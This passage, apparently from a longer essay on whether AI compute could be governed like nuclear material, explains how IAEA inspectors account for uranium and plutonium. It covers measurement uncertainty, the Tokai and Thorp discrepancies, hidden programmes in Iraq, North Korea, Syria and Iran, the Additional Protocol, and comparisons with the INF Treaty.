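The cycle starts before any nuclear material arrives. A government that decides to build a plant must send the IAEA a description of the building, the material it will handle and the route the material will take through it. Inspectors visit the finished plant to check that it matches the description, and they return from time to time in case the owner has changed something.

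The agency then divides the plant into material balance areas, which the *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines as areas where every transfer in or out can be measured and the amount inside can be established. A separate balance for each area helps show where a loss occurred. Measurements are taken at key measurement points, where the material is in a form suited to measurement. Plutonium dissolved in a well-stirred tank, for example, is easier to sample than plutonium powder clinging to the inside of a machine. Key measurement points are among the strategic points that West Germany and Japan bargained over.

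The operator keeps a ledger for each area and records every delivery, shipment and disposal in it. Entries are in grams for plutonium and enriched uranium, and in kilograms for natural uranium. The operator also records how the plant ran. Inspectors use a reactor's heat output, for instance, to help calculate how much plutonium has formed in the fuel.

The government sends the IAEA regular reports based on these ledgers, and the agency uses the reports to do some checks from Vienna, such as matching each shipment with a receipt elsewhere.

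### Checking the stock

About once a year the operator takes a physical inventory. At a plant that handles powders or liquids, this means stopping work, cleaning out the equipment and measuring whatever is there. This takes about a week at a large plant, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005) by Edwin Lyman, a critic of safeguards at plutonium plants who was then a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists. Inspectors arrive during the inventory or soon afterwards, with the operator's list of what they should find.

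They rarely have time to measure everything, so they choose items at random. Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and the inspectors want to know whether anyone has taken 8 kg. A thief could get that much by emptying four containers. The IAEA's formula for the number to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of containers, D is the number the thief would have to empty, and β is the chance of missing all of them. For a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty container, β is 0.1 and the inspectors must check 88 of the 200. If they are content with a 50 per cent chance, 32 are enough.

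A more careful thief would take 40 grams from every container. All 200 would then be short by 2 per cent, and checking more of them would help only if the instruments could detect so small a difference. Inspectors therefore combine many quick checks with a few precise ones. For a quick check, they hold a detector near the container and measure the gamma rays or neutrons coming through its wall. For a precise one, they take a small sample and send it to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria, where chemists use it up in the analysis.

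Once inspectors have measured a container's contents, they seal it. A typical seal closes a loop of wire or optical fibre that nobody can open without leaving evidence, and its unique markings prevent anyone from swapping it for another. Electronic seals also record when someone opens them. Cameras watch places such as storage ponds, and some send their pictures directly to the agency. Inspectors call the result "continuity of knowledge", meaning that last year's measurement is still valid because nothing has happened to the material since. A broken seal doesn't prove that anything is missing, but inspectors may have to measure the contents again.

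### Why the books rarely balance

After the stocktaking, the agency and the operator can compare the books with what they found. The difference is called material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (opening inventory + increases − decreases) − closing inventory.

The part in brackets is the amount that should be there according to the books. If a fuel factory starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg, it should have 600 kg left. If the operator finds 598 kg, the MUF is 2 kg. The MUF can also be negative, which means the plant seems to have gained uranium.

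A plant that handles material in bulk will nearly always have some material unaccounted for (MUF), even if everyone is honest. Each weighing and chemical analysis is slightly wrong. Some of the material sticks to pipes and filters, where the operator can only estimate it, and some leaves in waste that is hard to measure. A plant that reported an MUF of exactly zero every year would deserve a closer look, because an operator can make the books balance by adjusting the estimate of how much left in the waste.

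The 2 kg shortfall therefore can't be interpreted without the uncertainty of the whole balance, which statisticians express as a standard deviation. About two-thirds of results normally fall within one standard deviation of the true value. The IAEA has benchmarks from the 1970s for what different kinds of plant should achieve. The benchmark for a uranium fuel factory is 0.3 per cent, or 6 kg on 2,000 kg, so a shortfall of 2 kg is unremarkable. It is 1 per cent for plutonium at a reprocessing plant, 4 per cent for a scrap store and 25 per cent for a waste store.

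A thief can exploit this uncertainty by taking a small amount of material, keeping the records accurate, and hoping that the shortfall passes for measurement error. A thief can also falsify the records, for example by listing a half-empty container as full. The operator's figures will then balance, and inspectors will discover the theft only if they measure that container themselves. The agency therefore compares its own measurements with the operator's as well as checking the MUF. It also tracks the MUF from year to year, because a series of small losses can be more suspicious than one large one.

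At the end, the agency tells the government what its inspectors found and what it concludes. If it can't attribute a difference to measurement error, it investigates further.

### How much, and how soon

The agency plans its inspections around the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be ruled out. This amount varies by material. The agency also estimates how long a government would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts, and has traditionally set a goal for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion. The table shows the IAEA's amounts and conversion times, along with the detection goals listed by Lyman.

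| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

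The goals are looser for used fuel and low-enriched uranium because someone would still have to reprocess the fuel or enrich the uranium further. The goal for separated plutonium looks too loose, since a government could shape stolen plutonium into bomb parts in three weeks or less and still have a week before the inspectors' deadline. But the conversion times apply only if the government has already built and tested everything it needs, and they exclude the time to assemble the bomb. The agency may also extend the detection goals for countries where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

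Inspectors missed a deadline in Iran in 2025. They withdrew from the country after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear plants in June. The agency estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, enough for about ten significant quantities. On 30 July the agency reminded Iran of the one-month goal and said that verification was overdue. In November the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reported that nobody had verified the highly enriched uranium for five months, and that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the stocks at the attacked plants. The agency could no longer give any assurance that Iran hadn't diverted material, though this was not evidence that it had. The agency's last good figure was for 13 June, and it needed a new report from Iran and fresh measurements to replace it.

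### Counting fuel assemblies at a power reactor

Accountancy is easiest at an ordinary power reactor, because the fuel comes in assemblies, which are bundles of sealed metal rods that stay together from the fuel factory to the storage pond. Each assembly can have its own serial number. Nobody has to weigh uranium at the reactor, and the MUF should be exactly zero.

A reactor might start the year with 193 assemblies in its core, 600 used ones in the pond and 64 new ones in the store, for a total of 857. If it receives another 64 during the year and ships none, it should finish with 921. The account balances if inspectors count 921, but if they count 919, measurement error can't explain the difference and someone has to explain where two assemblies went. Lyman notes that two used assemblies from a common type of reactor contain roughly one significant quantity of plutonium.

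Inspectors also have to check that each item matches its description on the list, because a thief might leave a dummy in place of a real assembly. Used fuel makes the surrounding water glow blue, so they look down into the pond through a device that detects the glow. A newer instrument can detect whether a single rod is missing from a used assembly. Between visits, cameras can record the pond, and an intact seal on the closed reactor shows that nobody has reached the fuel inside. All this takes little work, and the standard agreement allows at most 50 person-days of routine inspection a year at a reactor. An inventory of AI chips by serial number would be more like a reactor's accounts than those of a plant that handles powders or liquids.

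The count of fuel assemblies is exact, but the operator can only calculate how much plutonium has formed inside the sealed rods. A reprocessing plant can first measure the plutonium directly when it dissolves the fuel. If it finds less than the operator calculated, either the calculation was wrong or some of the plutonium is missing.

### Measuring plutonium at a reprocessing plant

Once a reprocessing plant has dissolved the assemblies, inspectors have no serial numbers to check. *Unsafeguardable*, a critical analysis of enrichment and reprocessing, describes plants that process nuclear fuel in bulk as the "most stressing" for the IAEA to safeguard.

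Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and closes its balance annually, with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, or 80 kg. Even if nobody has taken any plutonium, the MUF will often be tens of kilograms above or below zero. The inspectors have to decide how large a shortfall should raise an alarm.

If inspectors set the threshold low, they will often accuse an honest operator. The false-alarm probability is the chance of an accusation when nothing is missing. To keep it at 5 per cent, inspectors need a threshold of 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg.

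The detection probability is the chance that the alarm goes off when plutonium is missing. If someone has taken exactly 132 kg, the alarm threshold, this probability is only 50 per cent, because measurement error is as likely to push the result below the threshold as above it. The probability reaches 95 per cent only when the true loss is 132 kg above the threshold. The total loss is then 264 kg (about 3.3 × 80 kg), or 33 significant quantities.

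The same test is almost useless for detecting the theft of a single significant quantity. If 8 kg is missing, the chance of an alarm is about 6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent when nothing is missing. The IAEA's example of a false-alarm probability is 1 per cent. If inspectors used that instead of 5 per cent, they would accuse fewer honest operators, but the loss they could detect with 95 per cent probability would rise to about 318 kg.

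These figures are close to those for a real plant. In 1990 Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the same calculation for the reprocessing plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho. With one balance a year, he got 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. According to Lyman, the IAEA used to acknowledge that it couldn't detect the loss of one significant quantity at such plants. It worked to a relaxed goal based on what measurement could achieve, but its 1991 inspection criteria no longer mentioned that goal. Lyman suspects that the agency dropped it partly to hide an embarrassing number.

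Better instruments alone are unlikely to solve the problem. The 1 per cent benchmark in the 2022 glossary is the same as when Miller wrote. A well-run plant may do better. But the uncertainty would have to fall from 80 kg to about 2.4 kg, or 0.03 per cent of the year's plutonium, for an annual balance to detect a loss of 8 kg with these probabilities.

### Narrowing the gap

A more promising approach is to close the balance more often. If the plant works 50 weeks a year, it handles 160 kg of plutonium each week, and 1 per cent of that is 1.6 kg. By the same calculation, a weekly balance would detect a sudden loss of about 5.3 kg, less than one significant quantity. Miller also found that weekly inventories could meet the goal for sudden thefts.

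A thief who takes material slowly is harder to catch. Stealing 8 kg over a year takes only 160 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly uncertainty. Inspectors can add up the 50 weekly results, but how much this helps depends on the kind of measurement error. If the errors are random, they partly cancel out, so the uncertainty of the yearly total is about 11 kg and inspectors could detect a loss of about 37 kg. If one instrument always reads 1 per cent too high, the errors add up, which brings the yearly uncertainty back to 80 kg and the detectable loss back to 264 kg. Frequent balances also cause more false alarms. With a 5 per cent chance of one each week, a plant with no thefts would have two or three a year.

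A full physical inventory takes about a week, so a plant could not take one every week and still operate. Operators instead use near-real-time accountancy, in which they estimate what is in each tank and machine while the plant keeps running. The accuracy of those estimates limits the accuracy of the method.

Seals and cameras make it harder to remove plutonium unnoticed, though they don't make the measurements more accurate. Radiation detectors can monitor the exits, and other instruments can record what moves through the plant when no inspector is present. A thief would have to get past these as well as hide the loss in the MUF. Inspectors can also be there in person. The standard agreement's limit on routine inspection at a plant with 8,000 kg of plutonium works out at nearly 2,700 person-days a year, enough for about nine full-time inspectors. It is hard to quantify how much all this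 adds. Lyman points out that the designers of the Rokkasho system considered full cooperation between the agency, the government and the operator the most important factor in its success, and a government that wanted to steal plutonium would be unlikely to cooperate. He also objects that the IAEA has to share a laboratory there with the plant's operator.

An accident at the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain gives some idea of how well accountancy works in practice. A pipe broke, and liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 significant quantities, leaked out over nine months. The leak went unnoticed for eight months, far longer than the one-month goal, even though the operator and Euratom had described near-real-time accountancy at Thorp as "fully operational" four years earlier. The first warning came in March 2005 from the accountants, who noticed that the plant seemed to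 be receiving less material than had been sent. Several of the safety instruments that should have detected the leak were not working.

A system that takes eight months to detect a loss of 190 kg can't be relied on to detect a loss of 8 kg within a month. But the accounts eventually showed that something was wrong, when other instruments had not. This fits the weaker version of premise 2, in which counting is necessary but not sufficient. Counting is nearly enough on its own at reactors, but at large plutonium plants inspectors also have to rely heavily on cameras, seals and their own presence on site.

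### The missing plutonium at Tokai

The best-known discrepancies arose at Tokai in Japan, which had a reprocessing plant and a factory that made fuel from plutonium and uranium. Lyman describes three of them and attributes them to untidy processes and poor measurement, not to theft.

At the fuel factory, which started up in 1988, plutonium powder settled in the corners and cracks of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handle it. By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator, PNC, had worked with American experts on an instrument to measure the powder in place, but its uncertainty was about 15 per cent, which on 69 kg is more than 10 kg. So even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the measurements couldn't rule out the loss of a significant quantity.

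The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open and recover the powder, and PNC resisted. The dispute remained unresolved until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, made it public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant and spent $100 million removing and cleaning out the old gloveboxes and installing new ones. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg, a great improvement, although 10 kg is still more than one significant quantity.

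Tokai also had a store of scrap from decades of making plutonium fuel. Press reports in the mid-1990s put its plutonium content at 100 to 150 kg. Much of the scrap was impure, and the available instrument could measure the worst of it only to within 10 to 50 per cent. Even at 10 per cent, the uncertainty on 150 kg is 15 kg, so inspectors could be confident of detecting a loss only if it reached about six significant quantities. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme to purify the scrap and mix it evenly, so that a small sample would represent the whole.

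The largest discrepancy was at the reprocessing plant. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that since 1977 the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the amount calculated to be in the used fuel it received. This was about 25 significant quantities, and nearly 3 per cent of all the plutonium the plant had processed. A few months later Japan revised the figure to 59 kg. It said that 106 kg had gone out with liquid waste, 12 kg was stuck to pieces of the metal tubes that had held the fuel, and 29 kg had decayed into another element, americium.

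The explanation is plausible, since one isotope of plutonium decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Lyman reasonably asked how Japan could arrive at such precise figures for waste that is so hard to measure. The remaining 59 kg was still more than seven significant quantities.

In all three cases accountancy revealed a discrepancy, but explaining it took years. Lyman blames the delay partly on the agency's reluctance to treat an unexplained shortfall as a possible violation. Japan had a good reputation and eventually paid for the clean-up. A government with something to hide could give the same explanations about dust and scrap, and inspectors would have trouble telling whether they were true until someone opened the equipment.

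*IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014), a Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project press release for a study at the University of Texas, argued that the agency still could not confidently detect the removal of many bombs' worth of material in time. The project proposed stopping enrichment and reprocessing from spreading to more countries, which would control supply rather than improve the counting.

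### Whether 8 kg is too much

Some critics also think the significant quantities are too large. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and designers have since learned to use less. If a country can make a bomb from 4 kg, inspectors looking for a loss of 8 kg could meet their goal and still miss enough material for a bomb.

Part of the answer is in the IAEA's glossary, which says that significant quantities allow for the material a bomb-maker would unavoidably lose while converting and shaping it, so they should be larger than the amount in the finished weapon. This explanation fits a bomb like the one used on Nagasaki reasonably well, since someone who started with 8 kg and lost a quarter would have 6 kg left. It is less convincing for a more efficient design. The words "cannot be excluded" in the agency's definition also suggest that the figure is cautious rather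 than typical.

Lyman also objects to the probabilities. In the 1970s, advisers to the agency settled on a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. He argues that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 people would accept more false alarms for a better chance of catching a thief, as they do at airports. But a false alarm at an airport delays a passenger by a few minutes, whereas one at a plutonium plant could mean stopping work and cleaning out the equipment, and would cast suspicion on an innocent government.

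Where inspectors count items, they could meet a lower significant quantity by checking more of them. In the store with 200 containers, a thief who needed only 4 kg would have to empty two containers instead of four, so inspectors would have to check 137 containers instead of 88 for the same 90 per cent chance of finding an emptied one. At the reprocessing plant, a lower figure would not change what the annual balance can detect, and the 264 kg would count as 66 significant quantities instead of 33.

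## Undeclared material and the limits of counting

All these checks start from the operator's list. In the store with 200 containers, inspectors who check 88 have a good chance of finding an emptied one, but they cannot find a 201st container that the operator has left off the list and keeps in another building.

Inspectors therefore distinguish between the correctness of a declaration and its completeness. A declaration is correct if the listed material is where the government says it is, in the stated amounts. It is complete if the government has left nothing out. Material accountancy mostly tests correctness. It can expose an omission if the hidden activity draws on declared material, such as when a secret enrichment plant takes uranium from a declared store. But a secret plant that uses only undeclared uranium has no effect on the accounts. The imagined country could declare its north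 reactor and report a MUF of zero there every year without declaring its south reactor.

### Iraq, North Korea and South Africa

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked its declared plants. According to Baker, its secret weapons programme operated in buildings next to them. Inspectors couldn't enter those buildings on a routine visit, and the agency rarely asked for the special inspections that might have got them in. Foreign intelligence services didn't alert inspectors in time either. Iraq had come close to making a bomb before the programme came to light, which happened only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War and the Security Council gave inspectors powers far beyond their usual ones.

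After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also planned to take uranium from an inspected reactor, which would have tested the counting directly. It dropped the plan because coalition bombing accidentally destroyed equipment it needed to turn the uranium into a weapon. Nobody can say whether the inspectors' accounts would have revealed the diversion in time.

Measurement did expose a false declaration in North Korea. The country's comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, and the first inspections showed that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. Some plutonium slowly decays into americium, as it did at Tokai, so chemists can estimate from a sample when the plutonium was separated. If a government claims to have done all its reprocessing on one occasion, but samples from its plant have different ages, the claim must be false.

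A contradiction like this doesn't show where the rest of the plutonium is. The agency investigated undeclared North Korean sites because of tips from the United States. Years of diplomacy probably slowed the programme, but North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty and later built nuclear weapons.

South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and then chose to give them up. Inspectors had to reconstruct what its plants had made, because a government could dismantle its bombs and still keep some of the material. Baker credits South Africa's cooperation with helping the agency learn what it takes to verify that a country has no undeclared plants.

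Reconstructing past production is difficult even with full cooperation. Suppose an enrichment plant used 100 tonnes of natural uranium, containing about 700 kg of uranium-235, before it closed. If the leftover uranium is 0.3 per cent uranium-235, it holds about 300 kg, so the enriched product should contain about 400 kg. If the true figure is 0.27 per cent, the product contains about 430 kg. An error of 0.03 percentage points therefore understates the uranium-235 in the product by 30 kg, which is more than one significant quantity.

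### Why the negotiators left the gap

The negotiators of 1970–71 knew that a government might leave something out, because the Hungarian delegate Otto Lendvai had raised the problem. They gave the agency the right to question a declaration, but few means of investigating it. Baker has collected four explanations from later experts:

- Negotiators expected national intelligence services to find secret plants and report them.
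- They thought most countries would find it too difficult to build all the plants needed for a self-contained nuclear industry.
- They believed governments would refuse to let inspectors search wherever they liked.
- They knew of no good method by which the agency could find hidden plants.

Baker warns that the experts usually cite little or no evidence for these explanations. People who already know about Iraq can easily invent sensible reasons for an old mistake.

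The explanation about access fits best with what governments said at the time, since they were worried about their sovereignty and industrial espionage. There is also some evidence that people trusted intelligence services. Baker quotes a 1983 IAEA report that described it as "probable" that such services would detect the construction of any significant undeclared plant. The report appeared more than a decade after the negotiations, but hindsight about Iraq can't have influenced it. The assumption about technical difficulty may have been reasonable in 1970, but Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

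Baker mainly criticizes the negotiators for making the system too hard to change when their assumptions failed. He acknowledges that they did so because they feared governments could use any flexibility to weaken inspections.

The law was only part of the problem, since the agency concluded after 1991 that its existing agreements already allowed it to take environmental samples and to demand the designs of new plants earlier. It then began to do both. It also began to use satellite images, which it considers the original agreements always allowed.

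### What the Additional Protocol added

The agency needed new agreements from governments to gain stronger powers. The Additional Protocol of 1997 (INFCIRC/540) is a voluntary supplementary agreement. A state that accepts it must declare many places that contain no nuclear material, including the other buildings on a nuclear site, workshops that make centrifuges, and closed nuclear plants. It must also declare its uranium mines and mills, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. The rule about other buildings covers the kind of place where Iraq hid its programme.

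A government that intends to cheat will presumably lie in the longer declaration too. But it has to keep more lies consistent, and it loses an innocent explanation if caught. Under the older agreements, a government had no duty to report a workshop that made centrifuges but held no uranium. If inspectors find such a workshop unreported in a country with the Protocol, the government has broken its agreement, whatever the workshop was for.

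Inspectors can visit the newly declared places at 24 hours' notice. At plants they already inspect, the notice can be as short as two hours, or less in exceptional cases, which leaves little time to clear anything away. They can also ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory examines the cloth for particles of nuclear material. Particles can remain after the owner removes the equipment, so inspectors may find evidence of an enrichment plant in an empty building. If the samples don't settle the matter, inspectors can look around and use radiation detectors.

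These powers have limits. If a state can't give access to a suspected location, it has to make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency at adjacent places or by other means. The Protocol also forbids the agency to check the additional information "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors still need a reason to look in a particular place and can't search a whole country for undeclared material the way they check a declared stock.

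States that accept the Protocol can get lighter routine inspections once the agency is satisfied that they have no hidden plants. This can take a long time, and for 2021 the agency reported that it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and the Protocol. The agency draws no conclusion about hidden plants in states that have only a comprehensive agreement.

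### The record so far

Baker finds no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Yugoslavia and South Korea reportedly diverted tiny amounts. He found no report of such an attempt in a wide range of sources, but he can't rule out one that nobody discovered. No state is known to have acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, although seven pursued them.

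The agency has been much worse at finding secret plants. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built them while under comprehensive agreements, and the agency failed to notice. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria, and the agency did not conclude until several years later, in 2011, that the building had "very likely" been one. The agency did not carry out a special inspection there, but its questions were useful. Syria said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital rooms from radiation, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration.

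Baker counts four countries in which the agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared plants. The agency's own routine methods were not the main reason for investigating in any of them. Tips from intelligence services were the main or only reason in North Korea, Syria and Iran, and the Gulf War was the reason in Iraq.

Governments give these tips voluntarily, and the accused country can dismiss them as forgeries. The agency's investigation can make an accusation more credible to other governments. But inspectors' connection with intelligence services can make them look like spies. In November 2026 the US State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, Iran complained that the reward might tempt inspectors into "clandestine intelligence gathering".

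This record is evidence against the strong version of premise 2, that inspection worked because the stock could be counted. Several governments kept their declared accounts in order while they ran secret programmes, and something other than the count usually exposed them. The record fits better with the weaker version, that counting is necessary but not sufficient. Governments that wanted a bomb mostly went to the trouble of building secret plants, which suggests that they expected inspectors to notice material missing from declared ones, though this isn't conclusive because some of them may have had little suitable material to take.

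The Additional Protocol has a better but shorter record. Baker, writing in 2023, knew of only one state, Iran, that had pursued nuclear weapons while applying it.

### What inspectors knew about Iran

Iran signed the Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and it applied the terms voluntarily for two periods. During the second, inspectors took samples at three undeclared locations and found particles of processed uranium at all three. They had learned of at least some of the locations from intelligence tips. According to MyJoyOnline, the agency reported in May 2025 that three of four suspect locations had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran denies that it ever sought a bomb.

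Iran stopped applying the Protocol in February 2021, but inspectors kept counting nuclear material at its declared plants, which they visited almost daily before the attacks of June 2025. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent.

That uranium was very close to weapons grade. In the idealised sum, a plant that starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium has to discard about 992 of them to reach 90 per cent, and it has already discarded about 988 by the time it reaches 60 per cent. Inspectors detected and reported this build-up while it was happening.

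On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had failed to comply with its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors and lost track of the uranium. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June, and that inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

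Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, said in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that hardly anyone doubted the agency's main findings, yet "bombs are still falling". He also noted that the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Inspectors can't determine a government's intentions by measuring its enriched uranium.

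### What other governments did about it

The NPT sets no penalties for breaking it. The agency can suspend its own assistance, ask for the return of materials and equipment supplied as aid, and suspend a state's membership privileges. None of these is likely to deter a government that badly wants a bomb. For anything stronger, the agency has to report the case and leave the decision to governments.

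The Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after finding it non-compliant. The Board is legally required to report such findings, but it deferred this one in June 2025 and again that September to give Iran time to cooperate (UK Government, 2026). Reuters reported that this was Iran's first referral in 20 years (Murphy, 2026). Twenty-three of the Board's 35 members voted for the referral, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) considered punishment unlikely because Russia and China can veto it.

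In October the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that Iran must give inspectors immediate access. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that Russia and China voted against the meeting's agenda. In 2025 the Council had already reinstated six older resolutions, which require Iran to stop enriching uranium. The agency can't tell whether Iran has obeyed them.

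Iran and the agency agreed on a way to resume inspections in September 2025, but Iran ended the agreement that November. In February 2026 the agency saw regular traffic in satellite pictures of a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its highly enriched uranium. It asked to check the stock and Iran refused. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in June and September, but Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that they had no access to other plants.

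As of 13 November 2026, the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. It didn't know the location of the 440.9 kg or of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Grossi proposed a gradual return of inspectors. Iran argued that it had no duty to accept full monitoring while the United States was threatening to attack it.

France, Germany, Britain and the United States reject this argument in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), saying Iran cannot suspend its obligations under any circumstances. The IAEA takes the same legal position. Iran also accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' authority as cover. Both rounds of strikes followed findings by the agency, though that doesn't prove the findings caused them. Still, a government that expects inspections to help its enemies choose targets has a strong reason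 to keep inspectors out, even if it has not diverted any nuclear material.

Inspectors detected Iran's enrichment and much of what it had hidden in the past, but other governments could not agree on what to do. When two of them used force, they damaged some of the plants and ended the count that had shown where the uranium was.

### What the chokepoint still does

Every route to a bomb needs fissile material, including routes that inspectors can't see. If inspectors are counting a country's reactor fuel, its government can't take that fuel without risking detection. About 625 kg of ordinary fuel enriched to 4 per cent contains 25 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity for highly enriched uranium. A plant has already done most of the enrichment work needed for a weapon. A government starting in secret with natural uranium needs about 6 tonnes to get the same amount, if it leaves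 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the waste, and it has to do all the enrichment itself.

If inspectors count a state's declared uranium, a state that wants to enrich uranium secretly needs an unreported mine or supplier, a plant to turn the uranium into gas, and a building full of centrifuges. A secret plutonium programme needs a reactor and a reprocessing plant. Each of these takes time and leaves signs that others may notice, such as an unusual purchase, a heat source on a satellite picture or an engineer who talks about the work. Counting the declared stock therefore makes cheating slower and easier to discover by other means. An AI agency looking for hidden data centres would need its count of declared chips to have the same effect.

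Baker notes that the secret programmes that escaped inspections under the older agreements were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. This is only limited reassurance, because Iraq's programme came close and was discovered as a result of a war that its government had started.

Counting gives less protection when a country openly accumulates material that is nearly ready for a bomb. Iran had declared its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and inspectors knew where it was. With that stock, Iran did not need to steal reactor fuel or start again with natural uranium. Once inspectors lost access, they could no longer locate the material in the country that was most useful for a bomb.

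## What makes a material suitable for counting

Premise 3 says that advanced AI depends on a stock with the same relevant properties as uranium and plutonium, so it matters which properties those are. The nuclear case suggests seven:

- Necessity: every route to the weapon requires the material.
- Scarcity of producers: few actors can make the material, and a newcomer would need a lot of time or help to join them.
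- Conservation: whatever leaves one place is missing there, and the stock grows only through production that inspectors can record.
- Detectability: an instrument can confirm what the material is and how much there is, without relying on the owner's word.
- A stable dangerous amount: there is a known quantity below which nobody can make a weapon, and it changes little over the years.
- A recognisable difference between permitted and forbidden use: an inspector can tell them apart without guessing what the owner intends.
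- Acceptable access: owners will let inspectors get close enough to measure.

Conservation, detectability and acceptable access make counting possible, while the other four properties make it worthwhile. Inspectors could account accurately for the world's gold because it doesn't multiply and is easy to weigh, but doing so wouldn't stop anyone from building a nuclear weapon.

An input is a chokepoint only if it is both necessary and scarce. A petrol engine can't run without air, but nobody could control engines by controlling air, because it isn't scarce. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) calls this combination "excludability" and argues that no AI input has it, including chips. The article also points out that even a crude first nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. Inspectors therefore have an obvious unit to plan around,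 the amount of material needed for one bomb.

The Acheson–Lilienthal *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) considered whether any particular material was necessary for atomic energy before anyone had designed an inspection system. The consultants wrote that control would be far harder if atomic energy came from a common material such as clay or iron. They concluded that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. A reactor can turn thorium, another heavy metal, into bomb material, but the process needs uranium to start.

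A bomb can be made with either plutonium or enriched uranium, so inspectors have to count both. Uranium ore is not especially scarce. The "Franck Report", an appeal by scientists on the bomb project in June 1945, warned that the United States could not prevent an arms race by cornering raw materials, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and the chance that it had no large uranium deposits was too small to rely on. The industry that turned ore into bomb material was scarce.

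### Missiles

The missiles covered by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty were easier to count than plutonium is. The treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* lists 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missile systems, or 2,692 in all. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* reports that the two countries had destroyed them, along with their launchers and support structures, by 1 June 1991.

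Each government told the other how many missiles of each type it had and where it kept them. Each then sent inspectors to check the other's list and watch the missiles being destroyed. A missile is counted as a single item, like a fuel assembly at a reactor, so the balance has no measurement error.

None of these missiles were permitted after the deadline, so an inspector who found one didn't have to ask what it was for. The consultants of 1946 had wanted the same advantage for nuclear plants, so they proposed making national ownership itself illegal. The rules, as well as the material, can therefore make forbidden use distinguishable from permitted use.

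Access to missile bases was a lot to ask, but both countries had such missiles and each got the same right to inspect the other. West Germany and Japan never had the reassurance of reciprocal inspections under the NPT.

Counting the old missiles could not prevent either country from building new ones. Baker finds that the strongest inspection systems for American and Soviet or Russian missiles had no known major failures and detected the few serious violations known to have been attempted, such as the development of a banned type of missile. But detection did not save the INF Treaty, which the United States left in August 2019 after a long dispute over a Russian cruise missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) describes the dispute.

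### Chemical ingredients

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and has its own inspectors. They have to deal with precursors, the ingredients of poisons such as nerve agents. Many precursors also have ordinary industrial uses.

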